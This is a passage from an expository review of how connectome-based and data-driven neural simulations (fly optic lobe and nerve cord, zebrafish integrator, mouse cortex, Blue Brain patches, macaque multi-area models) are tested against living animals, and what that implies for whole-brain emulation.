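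They then compared the models with 26 published studies of living flies. Some cells in the optic lobe respond mainly when light increases and others when it decreases. Experimenters had established this preference for 32 cell types, and the median prediction across the models was correct for all of them. The model that did best on the motion task got 30 right. The models also correctly predicted that two groups of cells, T4 and T5, respond to motion in particular directions, and that the cells that send them input do not.

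Models with the same wiring but random parameter values also predicted the preferences for light and dark well, so that result is little evidence that training helped. The random models predicted direction preferences poorly, however, as did trained models built with data on which cell types connect but not which individual cells do.

The models also had clear failures. Simulated Tm4, one of the cells that supply T5, responded to a brief flash with a voltage change in the wrong direction. T4c, a subtype of T4 that detects upward motion in real flies, preferred upward motion in some trained models and downward motion in others, and had no preference in a third group. The average task errors of these groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so models with T4c backwards did less than 0.4 percent worse on average than those with it right.

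The decoder can probably learn to interpret a reversed T4c almost as easily as a correct one. In a real fly, the neurons further along already respond to T4c activity as a signal of upward motion. If someone joined a reversed model to an accurate model of the central brain, the virtual fly might respond to upward motion as if it were downward. This is the kind of hidden fault at issue in the engineering argument, but a recording from T4c in a living fly is enough to reject the reversed models without simulating the central brain. The reversed models also had the light and dark preferences of two inhibitory inputs to T4 the wrong way round, and selecting models with the correct T4c corrected both.

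Lappalainen and colleagues suspected that the method worked partly because fly neurons connect to few of their possible partners. To check this, they trained copies of artificial networks with the same wiring to recognise handwritten digits and compared the activity of matching neurons. The median correlation was 0.85 when 10 percent of possible connections were present but 0.38 when 80 percent were, presumably because a densely connected network can do the same task in more ways. When the copies also had rough estimates of connection strength, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density. A densely wired circuit may therefore still be predictable if synapse counts are a good guide to synapse strength.

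### Holding the eyes still

When a fish moves its eyes to one side, neurons in its brainstem receive a short burst of signals that specifies the velocity of the movement. The eye muscles must then stay contracted, or the eyes would drift back. The oculomotor integrator keeps the muscles contracted by adding up the velocity signals over time and holding the total, which corresponds to eye position.

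In *Predicting modular functions and neural coding of behavior*, Vishwanathan, Sood and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 2,884 neurons, some of them only fragments, from the hindbrain of one larval zebrafish. An algorithm for finding densely connected groups divided the 540 most interconnected neurons into two groups. One group, of 289 neurons, connected mainly to neurons that control the eyes, and the other mainly to neurons that control the body. Synapses were about six times as dense within the groups as between them.

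The researchers modelled the eye-movement group and 54 output neurons in the abducens, the area that controls horizontal eye movements. They calculated the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i as

W_ij = ± β × N_ij / (total synapses onto neuron i)

N_ij is the number of synapses from j to i. Dividing by the total partly corrects for branches that leave the imaged block. The factor β is the same for every connection, and the signs come from earlier anatomical studies.

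The circuit holds a signal by feeding activity back into itself. If a pattern of activity would otherwise decay with time constant τ, feeding back a fraction λ of itself lengthens the time constant to τ/(1 − λ). With τ at 1 second, about the value that fitted best, the time constant becomes 20 seconds when λ is 0.95 and 33 seconds when λ is 0.97. This is the same amplification as in the feedback formula d = e/(1 − g), but here the loop lies inside the modelled circuit.

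Vishwanathan and colleagues chose β so that activity would persist, so the persistence was not a prediction. They also fitted τ and one overall scale factor. They then tested whether the wiring could predict how strongly different neurons signal eye position. They simulated a burst and compared the results with calcium imaging (fluorescence recordings of neural activity) from other larvae that were moving their eyes spontaneously in the dark. In both the model and the fish, neurons that receive balance signals showed little sensitivity to eye position, abducens neurons showed the most, and integrator neurons ranged widely. The model also correctly predicted that most of the persistent activity would consist of two patterns.

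In one control experiment, the researchers replaced synapses with places where two neurons merely came close to each other. The predicted sensitivities no longer matched the fish, which suggests the precise wiring matters. But in another, they divided the eye-movement neurons into two blocks and shuffled the connections within and between them, and the model still matched reasonably well. The recordings therefore support the division into two weakly linked subnetworks, but they don't distinguish shuffled connections inside them from the real ones, which an emulation at the level of neurons would need.

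The wiring and the recordings also came from different fish, so the comparison was between populations. The model predicted two peaks of sensitivity among the abducens neurons, one for each of two cell types. These peaks were not clearly visible in the recordings, where the two types were hard to distinguish.

The modellers had experimental reasons for leaving out connections with the other side of the brain and with the body-movement group. Earlier experiments had shown that each half of the brain can sustain the signal by itself, and the fish in the recordings could not move their bodies.

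### A walking rhythm from the nerve cord

A fly's ventral nerve cord is its equivalent of a spinal cord. *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking* (Pugliese, Chou and colleagues, 2025) models the part that controls the front legs, with 4,604 neurons and about 3.8 million synapses. A central pattern generator is a circuit that produces a rhythm from steady input, as the crab's pyloric circuit does.

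Each neuron has four unmeasured properties: its gain, firing threshold, maximum firing rate and time constant. This gives 18,416 free parameters, far more than in the fly visual model. Pugliese and colleagues ran the simulation repeatedly, each time drawing every value at random from a plausible range instead of fitting it. A result that appears in most runs probably comes from the wiring.

In the simulation, the modellers switched on each of 933 excitatory neurons that descend from the brain, one at a time, and looked for rhythmic activity in the leg motor neurons. Only 37 produced an average rhythm score above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neurons of a type called DNg100, which other researchers had already shown can make even a headless fly walk, were among the highest scorers. The simulated rhythm had roughly the same frequency as real steps, but this is weak evidence because the frequency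 depends on the range of time constants the modellers chose.

To find the source of the rhythm, they silenced neurons one by one and removed each one if the rhythm continued without it. In 62 percent of 1,024 attempts, this left the same three neurons. DNg100 excites the first, which excites the second. The second excites an inhibitory neuron, which suppresses both excitatory neurons until its own activity fades and the cycle begins again. When the researchers used the connectome of a different fly, most attempts left four neurons, including the same two excitatory neurons but a different inhibitory one. Pruning can find a circuit that is sufficient in the model, but the living fly may use other circuits as well.

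Pugliese and colleagues tested two predictions in flies, using light to activate chosen neurons. In the model, stimulating DNg100 more strongly made the rhythm faster. Headless flies also walked faster and stepped more frequently under stronger light, although the difference in step frequency between the medium and strongest light was not statistically significant. This comparison is closer to an isolated test than the others, because neither the model nor the fly had a brain. The model also predicted that DNb08, a different type of descending neuron, would produce rhythmic leg movements, and activating it in behaving flies did produce them. This second result is stronger evidence because the simulation was done before the experiment.

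The model's clearest failure is that its left and right legs keep no consistent timing with each other. It also activates only a few motor neurons, typically two to five with one connectome and six to nine with the other. The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* describes a 2026 preprint in which Salil Bidaye's team traced a five-neuron circuit at each leg, including a route across the body that could make opposite legs alternate. Only one of those five neurons is also in the simulation's three-neuron circuit.

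Bidaye's team also activated three types of descending neuron, including DNg100, in headless flies on slippery ground, in the air and with partly amputated legs. The flies made walking movements in every condition, but for two of the three types, coordinating all six legs seemed to require sensory signals from the legs. Slowing down also required these signals. A model of the isolated cord might therefore get the basic rhythm right but the gait wrong, and the modeller would need to add a body, before adding a brain, to correct the gait.

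### Predicting activity without copying the wiring

Researchers can also predict activity without a connectome. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice. They trained an artificial neural network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight of the mice as they watched natural videos. The network's core turns the video into visual features, taking into account the mouse's eye position, running speed and pupil size. The final stage, the readout, predicts each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of these features. For a new mouse, the researchers kept the core fixed and fitted the other parts.

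Accuracy was the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, divided by an estimate of the highest correlation that noise in the recordings would allow. With less than 30 minutes of training data from each new mouse, the median score passed 0.65 on videos not used in training. The model also predicted responses to kinds of image absent from its training, such as drifting striped patches, with a median score above 0.55 after 16 minutes of data.

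The mouse model used many more free parameters than the fly model. Its readout has 512 weights and two position values for each neuron. For one mouse with more than 70,000 recorded neurons, that comes to about 36 million parameters, excluding those in the core.

The model neurons are outputs of the network and do not send signals to one another. Silencing a real neuron affects the cells it connects to, but deleting a model neuron leaves the others unchanged, so the model cannot predict the result of that perturbation test. It is a simulation in the strict sense. Wang and colleagues describe their aim as a functional digital twin and do not claim that the network copies the circuit.

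Under the substitution argument, a simulation can serve as a part, but high predictive accuracy alone doesn't make it usable as one. This model takes videos as its main input, while real visual cortex receives spikes from the thalamus and other regions. Putting the model in the cortex's place in an assembled brain would require building a new input stage and testing the model again.

### What the successful tests have in common

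In every case the researchers could supply most of the input that mattered for the behaviour they were testing, or had good reason to leave the rest out.

| Model | Input supplied | Main omissions | Animals in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lappalainen and colleagues | Images at the photoreceptors | Central brain, electrical synapses, neuromodulators | Flies from 26 earlier studies |
| Vishwanathan and colleagues | Bursts that command eye movements | Other side of the brain, body-movement group, neuromodulators | Larval zebrafish moving their eyes in the dark |
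| Pugliese and colleagues | Steady drive to a descending neuron | Brain, sensory feedback from moving legs, neuromodulators | Headless flies for DNg100, behaving flies for DNb08 |
| Wang and colleagues | Video, eye position, running speed, pupil size | Any other signals from the brain and body | Awake mice with their heads fixed, watching videos |

Researchers also knew roughly what each circuit does. Lappalainen and colleagues could train their model only because they could state its task, and Vishwanathan and colleagues knew that the integrator's activity should persist. A training task for an arbitrary patch of frontal cortex would be much harder to specify.

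Another advantage of the fly's visual system is that its columns repeat. Even without a connectome, sharing parameters between columns would have cut the number of parameters Lappalainen and colleagues had to find from 2.2 billion to about 3 million. Sharing works only if they can sort the cells correctly. When they reduced the cell types to three broad groups (excitatory, inhibitory and mixed), the predictions became about as poor as those of the random models.

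### Did researchers choose circuits that are easy to separate?

A sceptic could reply that these successes were predictable. The optic lobe has a clear input from the eye, fish can hold an eye position with half of the integrator, and headless flies can walk. Biologists had studied these circuits for decades partly because they work fairly independently. John Tuthill, who helped lead the nerve cord study, told The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* that most published models had predicted simple functions that recordings had already explained. Successes with such circuits are little evidence that simulations of the hippocampus or the prefrontal cortex would work as well.

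The objection is a fair warning against generalising, but the engineering argument's fourth step is still wrong. That step is the claim that researchers can test fidelity only after integration, and because it covers every circuit, one good counterexample refutes it. The fly visual model is one, because it made predictions about individual cell types without a central brain, and recordings from flies confirmed many of them and exposed an error in Tm4.

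How often the parts-first order would work depends on how common separable circuits are. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* analyses a model of activity based on the fly brain's wiring and finds that small, largely independent groups of neurons describe that activity best. In the model, stimulating one group had little effect outside it. This is encouraging, but other analyses find short paths between almost any two neurons in the fly brain, and neuromodulators could link groups that look independent in the wiring. According to the paper, experimenters still need to perturb real neurons to learn how far signals travel.

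Testing predictions about poorly understood cells would answer the sceptic better. Lappalainen and colleagues predict that several cell types other than T4 and T5, including TmY3, may also detect motion. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) predicts from wiring that six other cell types in the optic lobe help the fly see shapes. If recordings confirm most of these predictions, it will be harder to attribute the earlier successes to a choice of familiar examples. The DNb08 experiment is a small step in that direction.

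Some evidence, however, suggests that predictions based on wiring can be wrong. The Transmitter reports that Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin compared such predictions with recordings from the medulla, a part of the optic lobe with at least 100 cell types. Large neurons did not necessarily respond to large areas of the visual scene, although many models assume they do, and cell types that shared some of their connections did not necessarily respond alike. Clandinin thinks a connectome simulation gives a sketch of what an area does but is unreliable about individual cells.

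These findings count most heavily against simple rules that infer a cell's function from its size or its immediate inputs. The trained fly model does more than apply such a rule. Nineteen cell types have the kind of lopsided input that direction selectivity requires, but the models predicted direction selectivity in only 12 of them. Still, the best-studied cells may be the easiest to predict, so even in the optic lobe, a model that predicts them well may not do as well on the others.

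### Average responses and changes of state

Matching a neuron's average response is also a lower standard than emulation. Suppose a neuron fires ten spikes in response to a picture when the animal is alert and two when it is drowsy, and the animal is alert half the time. A model that always predicts six spikes would match the average but be off by four each time the picture is shown.

The choice of neurons can also hide this problem. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* describes recordings of 29,608 neurons in mouse visual cortex, of which the researchers analysed only the 14,504 that responded reliably to repeated images. That is a sensible way to study vision, but the excluded half may contain many cells whose activity depends on something other than the image, and missing input from the rest of the brain would matter most for those cells.

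Wang and colleagues gave their model some information about the animal's state, but removing the part that processes running speed and pupil size reduced its accuracy by only 2.8 percent. This seems to conflict with the evidence that movement and arousal strongly affect mouse cortex, probably because the test mainly measured the response to the video in animals that were watching passively. Removing the same part might reduce accuracy much more if the mice had to search for food or avoid a threat.

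None of the three connectome models includes neuromodulators, so a change of state can't alter how their neurons respond. *Connectomes* describes a connectome-based simulation as "a twin of the wiring, run under assumed dynamics in a single state". Lappalainen and colleagues accept that modulation plays a role in the fly's motion circuit. Vishwanathan and colleagues say the integrator's persistent activity varies with context in ways their model does not explain.

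A model can fit behaviour well in one situation and still lack a mechanism that the real brain has. *Visuomotor decision-making through multifeature convergence in the larval zebrafish hindbrain* presents a model of how young zebrafish combine motion and brightness when deciding how to move. Adding mutual inhibition between the model's two motion-sensing groups did not improve its fit to behaviour, yet the anatomy and recordings show that the real brain has such inhibition. Some neurons in the fish also behaved as if competing options were suppressing one another, an effect that was not necessary for the model to fit the behaviour. The paper suggests that the fish may use these neurons only in certain states, such as when escaping several threats at once.

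Zanichelli and colleagues want validators to test behaviour and responses to perturbation as well as predictions of activity. A demanding test of the fly visual model would keep all 734 parameters fixed and compare its predictions with recordings from the same cell types in resting flies, walking flies, and flies given a neuromodulator. If the model failed in one state, researchers could add the neuromodulator's measured effects and test the circuit again in a state they had not used for fitting. They could do this before anyone emulates the central brain, provided they can measure or control the modulators that reach the optic lobe.

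## Simulated pieces of cortex with artificial input

Researchers can supply the main input to a model of the fly's optic lobe by showing it a picture, but nobody has recorded more than a small sample of the signals that reach a patch of mammalian cortex. Modellers therefore give a simulated patch artificial input, usually random noise, and adjust that input until the patch behaves like living cortex. Because the input is adjusted this way, the patch's behaviour in a test depends partly on the input chosen.

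### How much input is missing

The most detailed example comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss research centre. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of the rat's somatosensory cortex, which handles touch. The model excludes the area devoted to the whiskers. It has 4.2 million neurons and 13.2 billion synapses, and is about 140 times larger than the earlier Blue Brain model in which Nolte and colleagues studied chaos. About two thirds of the synapses its neurons should have are still missing, because they come from neurons in the rest of the brain.

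Most of the experiments used a smaller patch of about 210,000 neurons in seven neighbouring columns of cortex. For this patch, Isbister and colleagues estimate that the missing synapses outnumber those in the model by seven to one. The simulated neurons therefore get only about an eighth of their normal connections from one another.

Other modellers are more optimistic about patches of this size. *Scalability of asynchronous networks is limited by one-to-one mapping* (van Albada, Helias and Diesmann, 2014) says that a patch of roughly 100,000 neurons can contain most of its neurons' synapses. It assumes that any two neurons in the patch have about a one in ten chance of being connected, which gives each neuron about 10,000 local synapses. Isbister and colleagues base their estimate on a map of long-distance connections in the mouse brain. On either estimate, a large share of the input is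 missing.

Without surrogate input, the Blue Brain model produced no activity. Small slabs of living cortex also stay silent for long periods between bursts, and the simulations covered seconds rather than minutes, so this isn't evidence that the model is wrong. But silence is too easy to reproduce for an isolated test to mean much. Giving every neuron the same amount of noise didn't work either, because some groups of neurons became highly active while others stayed silent, or the whole network fired in synchronised bursts.

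### Checking the cells and synapses first

Isbister and colleagues first set the properties of single neurons in the patch, then those of synapses, and only then looked at the network's activity. They did not change a value set at one level when they moved to a higher one. They argue that a synapse with the right strength in a test of two cells should also have the right strength in the network. Without this rule, they could have adjusted thousands of synapse strengths until the network's activity looked right.

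The modelers started from 1,017 reconstructed cell shapes and adjusted the density of ion channels in different parts of each cell to make it fire like real neurons in a dish. They discarded cells that still differed too much from the recordings. For the large pyramidal cells of layer 5 (cortex has six layers, numbered from the surface down), they also checked how much signals weaken along the cell's branches.

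To test the synapses, the modellers simulated pairs of connected neurons, made one fire and measured the voltage change in the other. Across 27 types of connection, the average size of this change had a correlation of 0.99 with measurements from real tissue. This mainly shows that the fitting worked, because the modellers had used the same measurements to set the synapses' strengths. They reused them because data on pairs of neurons are so scarce. For the variability of the response from one spike to the next, the correlation was 0.63 across ten types of connection.

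A comparison with separate experiments on input from the thalamus suggested that one pathway in the model, to a group of inhibitory neurons in layer 6, was too strong relative to the others, and that another, to the excitatory neurons of layer 5, was too weak. The modellers could find both problems without running the network or simulating the rest of the brain.

### Tuning the noise

To replace the missing synapses, Isbister and colleagues inject a fluctuating excitatory conductance, g, into the body of each model neuron. It wanders at random but keeps returning to an average value, g₀, with a time constant τ:

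dg/dt = −(g − g₀)/τ + random noise

The modellers scale the average and the fluctuations to each cell's electrical properties, and each cell's noise is independent of its neighbours'.

They then look for the amount of noise that produces realistic firing rates in nine populations: the inhibitory neurons of layer 1, and the excitatory and inhibitory neurons of layers 2 and 3 (which the model treats as one), 4, 5 and 6. Electrodes tend to pick up the most active neurons, so recorded averages are probably too high, by an unknown factor. The modellers therefore aim for the same percentage of the recorded rate in every population, between 10% and 100%, to preserve the proportions between them. The procedure has four steps.

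1. They disconnect all the neurons from one another and measure how fast each population fires at different noise levels.
2. They reconnect the neurons and run the network, guessing at first that the connections make no difference to firing rates.
3. They compare the connected and disconnected rates and fit a curve to the relationship for each population.
4. They use the curve to choose new noise levels, and repeat steps 2 to 4 until the rates are close to their targets.

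The first calibration took five rounds of ten simulations, each covering 6.5 seconds of activity. The modellers eventually calibrated 60 combinations of target rate, noise variability and calcium concentration, and all but one avoided network-wide bursts.

Matching the firing rates does not validate the model, because the modellers could adjust nine noise levels to match nine rates. The amount of noise each population needed is better evidence. Populations estimated to be missing more synapses, based on the length of their neurons' branches, needed more noise. The calibration had not used these estimates, so the noise does seem to stand in for missing input, at least on average. This relationship would be less expected if the noise had mainly been correcting faults inside the patch.

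### Which experiments the patch reproduced

Isbister and colleagues recreated five published experiments, but used two of them to choose the model's settings. In those two, other researchers had recorded from the cortex of anaesthetised rats and awake mice when something touched or moved a whisker. The modellers sent spikes into the patch along simulated fibres from the thalamus, with timings based on recordings from living animals. They tried 72 combinations of settings, and 21 passed an initial test of how soon each population responded to a flick of a whisker and how soon the response faded. In those 21, the inhibitory neurons of layer 4 still responded too late.

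For the other three experiments, they kept one of the successful combinations, in which the neurons fired at 30 percent of the recorded rates. The first repeated an experiment by Varani and colleagues (2022), who had used light to suppress excitatory neurons in layer 4 of the mouse cortex and found that this reduced the voltage response of neurons in layers 2 and 3 to a whisker movement. The model showed the same reduction. The modellers had set the strength of the simulated light to match its measured effect on layer 4, but had not fitted the response in layers 2 and 3, so this was a fair test. They then cut only the connections from layer 4 to layers 2 and 3, which Varani and colleagues could not do in an animal, and saw almost the same reduction. Experimenters could test this prediction if they ever find a way to block those connections alone.

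In the second experiment, Shapiro and colleagues (2022) studied the visual cortex of mice. They activated PV neurons, a type of inhibitory neuron named after a protein it contains, and this changed how cells responded to striped patterns of different contrast. To imitate this in a model of touch cortex, Isbister and colleagues sent a moving pattern of activity through the thalamic fibres and adjusted its strength until the responses were roughly comparable to those in the mice. Activating PV neurons then increased their own response to contrast and reduced that of excitatory cells, as in the mice. But in the mice, some inhibitory neurons of another type, which contain somatostatin, also responded reliably to contrast, and none did in the model.

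The third comparison is harder to interpret. Prince and colleagues (2021) stimulated ten excitatory neurons in a slice and detected the signal in nearby inhibitory neurons. In the model, stimulating ten neurons had little detectable effect, but stimulating 1,000 had a clear one. Isbister and colleagues had expected to need more neurons because they were simulating the intact brain, where synapses are less reliable and background activity is stronger. That explanation is plausible, but overly weak connections in the model would give the same result. Running the model under slice conditions, with more calcium and no surrogate input, would help distinguish these explanations.

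### Joining the patch to its neighbours

Isbister and colleagues next ran the whole model with the noise levels they had calibrated for the seven columns. The connections between regions gave each neuron 45 percent more synapses on average. Activity remained stable at targets between 10 and 25 percent of the recorded rates. The whole network began to burst at 30 percent, the setting they had used for the last three experiments.

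Proponents of early integration would expect this kind of failure. The patch had passed several tests, but none had revealed that it would become unstable when connected to its neighbours. Isbister and colleagues interpret the result as a prediction that this part of the cortex cannot sustain higher firing rates. It might instead mean that feedback between the regions is too strong in the model. Double counting could also be part of the cause. The noise had replaced input from neighbouring regions, and the modellers did not reduce it when simulated connections supplied some of that input.

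Even in the stable simulations, some regions fired faster than their targets. Short packets of synchronised activity appeared in layer 6 and were the main source of correlated firing, unlike in the smaller patch. In living rats, similar packets occur in layers 5 and 6.

The response to a stimulus changed much less. Near the stimulated site, the full model responded to a simulated whisker flick almost exactly as the seven columns had, with similar delays and a similar decline. It also produced later responses in distant regions, which a small patch cannot produce. Tests of the patch were therefore a good guide to the full model's immediate response to a stimulus but a poor guide to the stability of its background activity.

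### What the reviewers questioned

In *eLife*'s published reviews of *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)*, one reviewer objected that only one figure dealt with the full model. In their final assessment, the editors called the results solid but noted that a much smaller portion of the model would probably have been enough to obtain them. The same reviewer doubted the claim that a single set of parameters reproduced many experiments, because the modellers had varied the overall level of stimulation, and complained that they often compared heavily processed measurements instead of raw firing rates.

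The reviewer also asked why a model without the whisker area relied so heavily on whisker experiments. Isbister and colleagues replied that they knew of no comparable data from the regions they modelled. They had also combined measurements from rats and mice, and from young and adult animals. This is normal in the field, and all 19 data-driven models of rodent circuits in a review they cite mixed sources in some way. In *Comments and General Discussion on “The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity”*, DeFelipe asks what a simulation of a circuit means if the circuit is incomplete or a hybrid of several brain regions. A hybrid may reveal principles that many cortical circuits share, but the mixing matters a great deal for an emulation, because a hybrid has no single biological original to measure its fidelity against.

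A second reviewer questioned the use of independent noise for each model neuron, because real inputs to the cortex tend to rise and fall together. Even a weak correlation could make a large difference. Suppose 1,000 neurons each receive noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the noise is independent, their average input has a standard deviation of about 0.03. If each pair of inputs has a correlation of 0.01, that rises to about 0.10. Isbister and colleagues accept the point and predict that correlated input would make the neurons' background activity more correlated too.

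That reviewer also suggested checking whether stimulating the model's PV neurons makes them fire less, a counterintuitive effect that other researchers had seen in living mice. The modellers found the effect in layer 6, but only during strong simulated visual stimulation, whereas the mice had shown it without performing any task. This partial agreement is useful evidence because nobody had designed or tuned the model to produce the effect.

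### How other models supply the missing input

The model of Potjans and Diesmann (2014) is far simpler. It represents the cortex beneath one square millimetre of surface with about 77,000 neurons, which all follow the same basic equations and differ mainly in their connections. Each neuron receives random spikes through extra excitatory synapses. The number of these synapses varies by population, but each synapse receives spikes at the same average rate.

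The Allen Institute's model of mouse primary visual cortex (Billeh and colleagues, 2020) is closer in size to the seven Blue Brain columns. Isbister and colleagues point out that its outside input arrives through synapses on the neurons' branches, which is more realistic than injecting noise into the cell body. However, Billeh and colleagues adjusted the strengths of the model's internal connections to obtain realistic firing rates.

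| Model | Surrogate input | Main adjustment to obtain realistic firing |
|---|---|---|
| Potjans and Diesmann | Random spikes through extra synapses | One background rate for all populations |
| Billeh and colleagues | Spikes through synapses on the branches | Strengths of connections inside the patch |
| Isbister and colleagues | Independent noise in each cell body | Strength of the noise for each population |

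These choices determine whether an error in the surrogate input leads to a lasting error in the patch. If the input to one population is too weak and modellers compensate by strengthening connections inside the patch, that change will remain when they later replace the surrogate with a model of the neighbouring cortex. An adjustment to the noise alone would be discarded with the noise. For a parts-first order, the Blue Brain rule of leaving the component alone therefore seems safer, even though its noise is less realistic. Potjans and Diesmann's model has the fewest numbers to adjust, so a match between its layer-specific firing rates and recordings is stronger evidence.

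Many models fall somewhere in between. *Multiscale model of primary motor cortex circuits* describes more than 20,000 simulations of a patch of mouse cortex with over 10,000 neurons. As a final step, the modellers searched for values of the model's poorly constrained parameters that gave reasonable firing patterns. Such a search can find a useful model, but those firing patterns can't then be used to test it.

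### Why a smaller network behaves differently

Replacing real connections with noise can change a network's behaviour even when firing rates stay the same. Van Albada and colleagues explained why this happens in networks with fewer synapses than the brain.

Let each neuron receive K synapses of strength J from other neurons in the network. Three quantities matter.

- The average input from the network is proportional to J × K.
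- The variance of that input, which measures its fluctuations, is proportional to J² × K if the inputs are nearly independent.
- The effective connectivity, W, is the strength with which the network's activity feeds back on itself. It is roughly S × J × K, where S is the sensitivity of a neuron to a small extra input.

A neuron's firing rate depends on the average and variance of its total input. The correlations between neurons depend on W. In the simplest case, with one population and no delays, the correlation between two neurons contains a part that fades with a time constant of τ/(1 − W), where τ is the time constant of a single neuron. Changing W changes how quickly this part fades, so preserving the correlations requires preserving W. van Albada and colleagues prove the same for several populations with delays, apart from exceptions such as networks with special symmetries.

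Now suppose a modeller removes half of the synapses. To keep W the same, the remaining synapses must be twice as strong. But then J² × K doubles, so the fluctuations from inside the network grow. The modeller can offset this by making the outside input less noisy, until it has no fluctuations left to remove. The smallest fraction of synapses that a modeller can keep is therefore

internal variance / (internal variance + external variance).

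Van Albada and colleagues found that when outside input supplies a tenth of the variance, a detailed model of a cortical microcircuit must keep at least about 90 percent of its synapses. With fewer, their method cannot preserve both the firing rates and the correlations. In a simpler network with more external noise, they could go down to 73 percent.

Modellers sometimes scale the strength of synapses by 1/√K instead, which keeps the fluctuations the same but changes W. When van Albada and colleagues used this rule to enlarge a network of 10,000 inhibitory neurons to 50,000, the larger network developed strong oscillations, even though they kept the average and variance of the input the same. If the modeller preserves W and stays above the limit, halving both the neurons and the synapses per neuron roughly doubles the correlations, and multiplying them by the ratio of the two sizes corrects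 for this.

Van Albada and colleagues say that any model that replaces some of the brain's internal connections with outside input is "in some sense downscaled". Their formula doesn't apply directly to the Blue Brain patch, because cutting out a block of cortex removes particular long-distance connections instead of thinning all connections evenly. But the same problem arises, because noise can't replace loops that run through neighbouring regions. If those loops contribute to W in the living brain, independent noise can't restore the correlations they produce unless the modeller distorts the connections inside the patch.

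### Thirty-two connected areas

Schmidt and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of coupling more directly. They modeled 32 areas of the macaque's visual cortex, each as a patch similar to Potjans and Diesmann's, with about 4 million neurons in total. They then varied the strength of the synapses between areas.

With weak coupling, the neurons fired irregularly and at low, fairly steady rates. With stronger coupling, activity rose and fell slowly and spread between areas, mostly from higher visual areas back to lower ones. The spiking in the model's primary visual cortex then looked more like recordings from living monkeys, and the correlations between areas looked more like those in fMRI scans of monkeys at rest. To keep activity stable, the synapses between areas had to be stronger onto inhibitory neurons than onto excitatory ones.

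The spread of activity and the correlations between areas involve several areas, so no test of a single patch could have revealed them. But an isolated patch of primary visual cortex might show the slow fluctuations if its surrogate input also rose and fell slowly. A validator who supplied steady noise could wrongly reject an accurate patch because it lacked these fluctuations. Worse, a modeller might alter the patch's internal connections until it generated the fluctuations by itself, damaging a good component to make up for bad input.

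Joining the areas also exposed a problem with stability. In related work on the same cortical network, Schuecker and colleagues had to adjust the connections to prevent unrealistically high activity. Small changes were enough, which the researchers took as a sign that the network was close to an instability, where feedback enlarges small errors most.

### When tuning hides an error

Artificial input can conceal a faulty component because the modeller chooses it to make the output look right. If a patch has one population, whose firing rate r equals the outside input s plus feedback from its own activity, w × r, then r = s/(1 − w). A modeller who has the wrong w can therefore still get the right r by adjusting s.

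| | Real patch | Faulty model |
|---|---|---|
| Internal feedback, w | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Outside input, s | 2.5 | 1 |
| Firing rate at rest | 5 | 5 |
| Firing rate when a stimulus adds 1 to the input | 7 | 10 |

The model's feedback is much too strong, but a modeller who doesn't know the real value of s can still get the correct resting rate by lowering s from 2.5 to 1. The mistake shows up when the stimulus is applied, because the model's response to the stimulus is two and a half times too large.

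Something similar happened in the Blue Brain model when Isbister and colleagues rewired its inhibitory neurons to follow rules seen in electron microscope images of mouse cortex. PV neurons, for example, now connected mostly on or near the bodies of their target cells. This changed the firing rates, so the modellers recalibrated the noise until the rewired patch reached the same target rates as the original. At most one of the two wiring patterns can be right for a given piece of cortex, but the modellers could not distinguish them by their resting firing rates. The patches did respond differently to a whisker flick. Excitatory neurons in layers 2 and 3 responded more strongly in the rewired patch, and responses came later in every layer.

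A validator can therefore set the noise using firing rates at rest, then test the model on other measurements, such as responses to stimuli or correlations. With a neuronal time constant of 10 milliseconds, the formula of van Albada and colleagues gives correlations that fade over 20 milliseconds in the real patch above and 50 in the faulty model. But their proof assumes that the outside inputs to different neurons are independent. If real inputs are correlated, as the second reviewer of the Blue Brain paper argued, a mismatch might come from the input instead of the patch.

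Validators should also vary the surrogate and check which results hold. Isbister and colleagues varied the strength and variability of their noise, and the settings that passed the whisker test formed one continuous region instead of a few isolated points. Within that region, the relative sizes of the responses in different populations hardly changed, so that result doesn't depend on precise noise settings. They did not try correlated noise, or noise that arrives along the branches of the cells. *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity* later used the same patch and the same kind of independent noise to study groups of neurons that fire together, where correlations in the input could matter a great deal.

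The best remedy is to record the missing input. The whisker tests already used thalamic spike timings from living animals, but for the flick of a whisker, those timings and the cortical recordings came from different experiments. The whisker moved for 3 milliseconds in one and 2 in the other, so the modellers had to shorten the thalamic response. The second reviewer recommended data from mice whose thalamus and layer 4 had both been recorded during the same task. Those recordings showed that PV neurons in layer 4 filter out signals about the animal's own movements. Reproducing that filtering would be a harder test than matching delays, which the reviewer thought probably depend mostly on distance and the number of synapses along the way. Isbister and colleagues said they would consider the suggestion for a future model of the mouse.

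Input from other cortical areas is harder to obtain because it arrives along so many fibres. Experimenters could record a sample of these fibres in an awake animal, measure how strongly their activity varies together, and generate artificial input with the same statistics for the rest. They could then replace the tuned noise with this input without changing any other setting. If the patch still predicted recordings the modellers had not used, they would have good reason to trust it. If its predictions got worse, the old noise had probably been compensating for a fault in the patch, provided the sample was representative.

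## Models of whole nervous systems and how they are tested

A model of an entire nervous system includes every brain region, so it avoids the artificial input that makes simulated patches of cortex hard to judge. The engineering argument holds that researchers can test fidelity only after integration. If that were true, models of whole animals should by now have passed stricter tests than models of single circuits. Modellers have tried to build whole-animal models of the worm, the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish, but the tests of each have covered much less than the models do.

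### Why the worm's connectome wasn't enough

Researchers have had a wiring diagram of *C. elegans* since 1986. It lists about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells. Nobody has turned it into an emulation that the field accepts. According to a 2025 essay in Asterisk, David Dalrymple, who was working on a worm simulation at MIT, wrote in 2011 that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. He abandoned his project in 2012.

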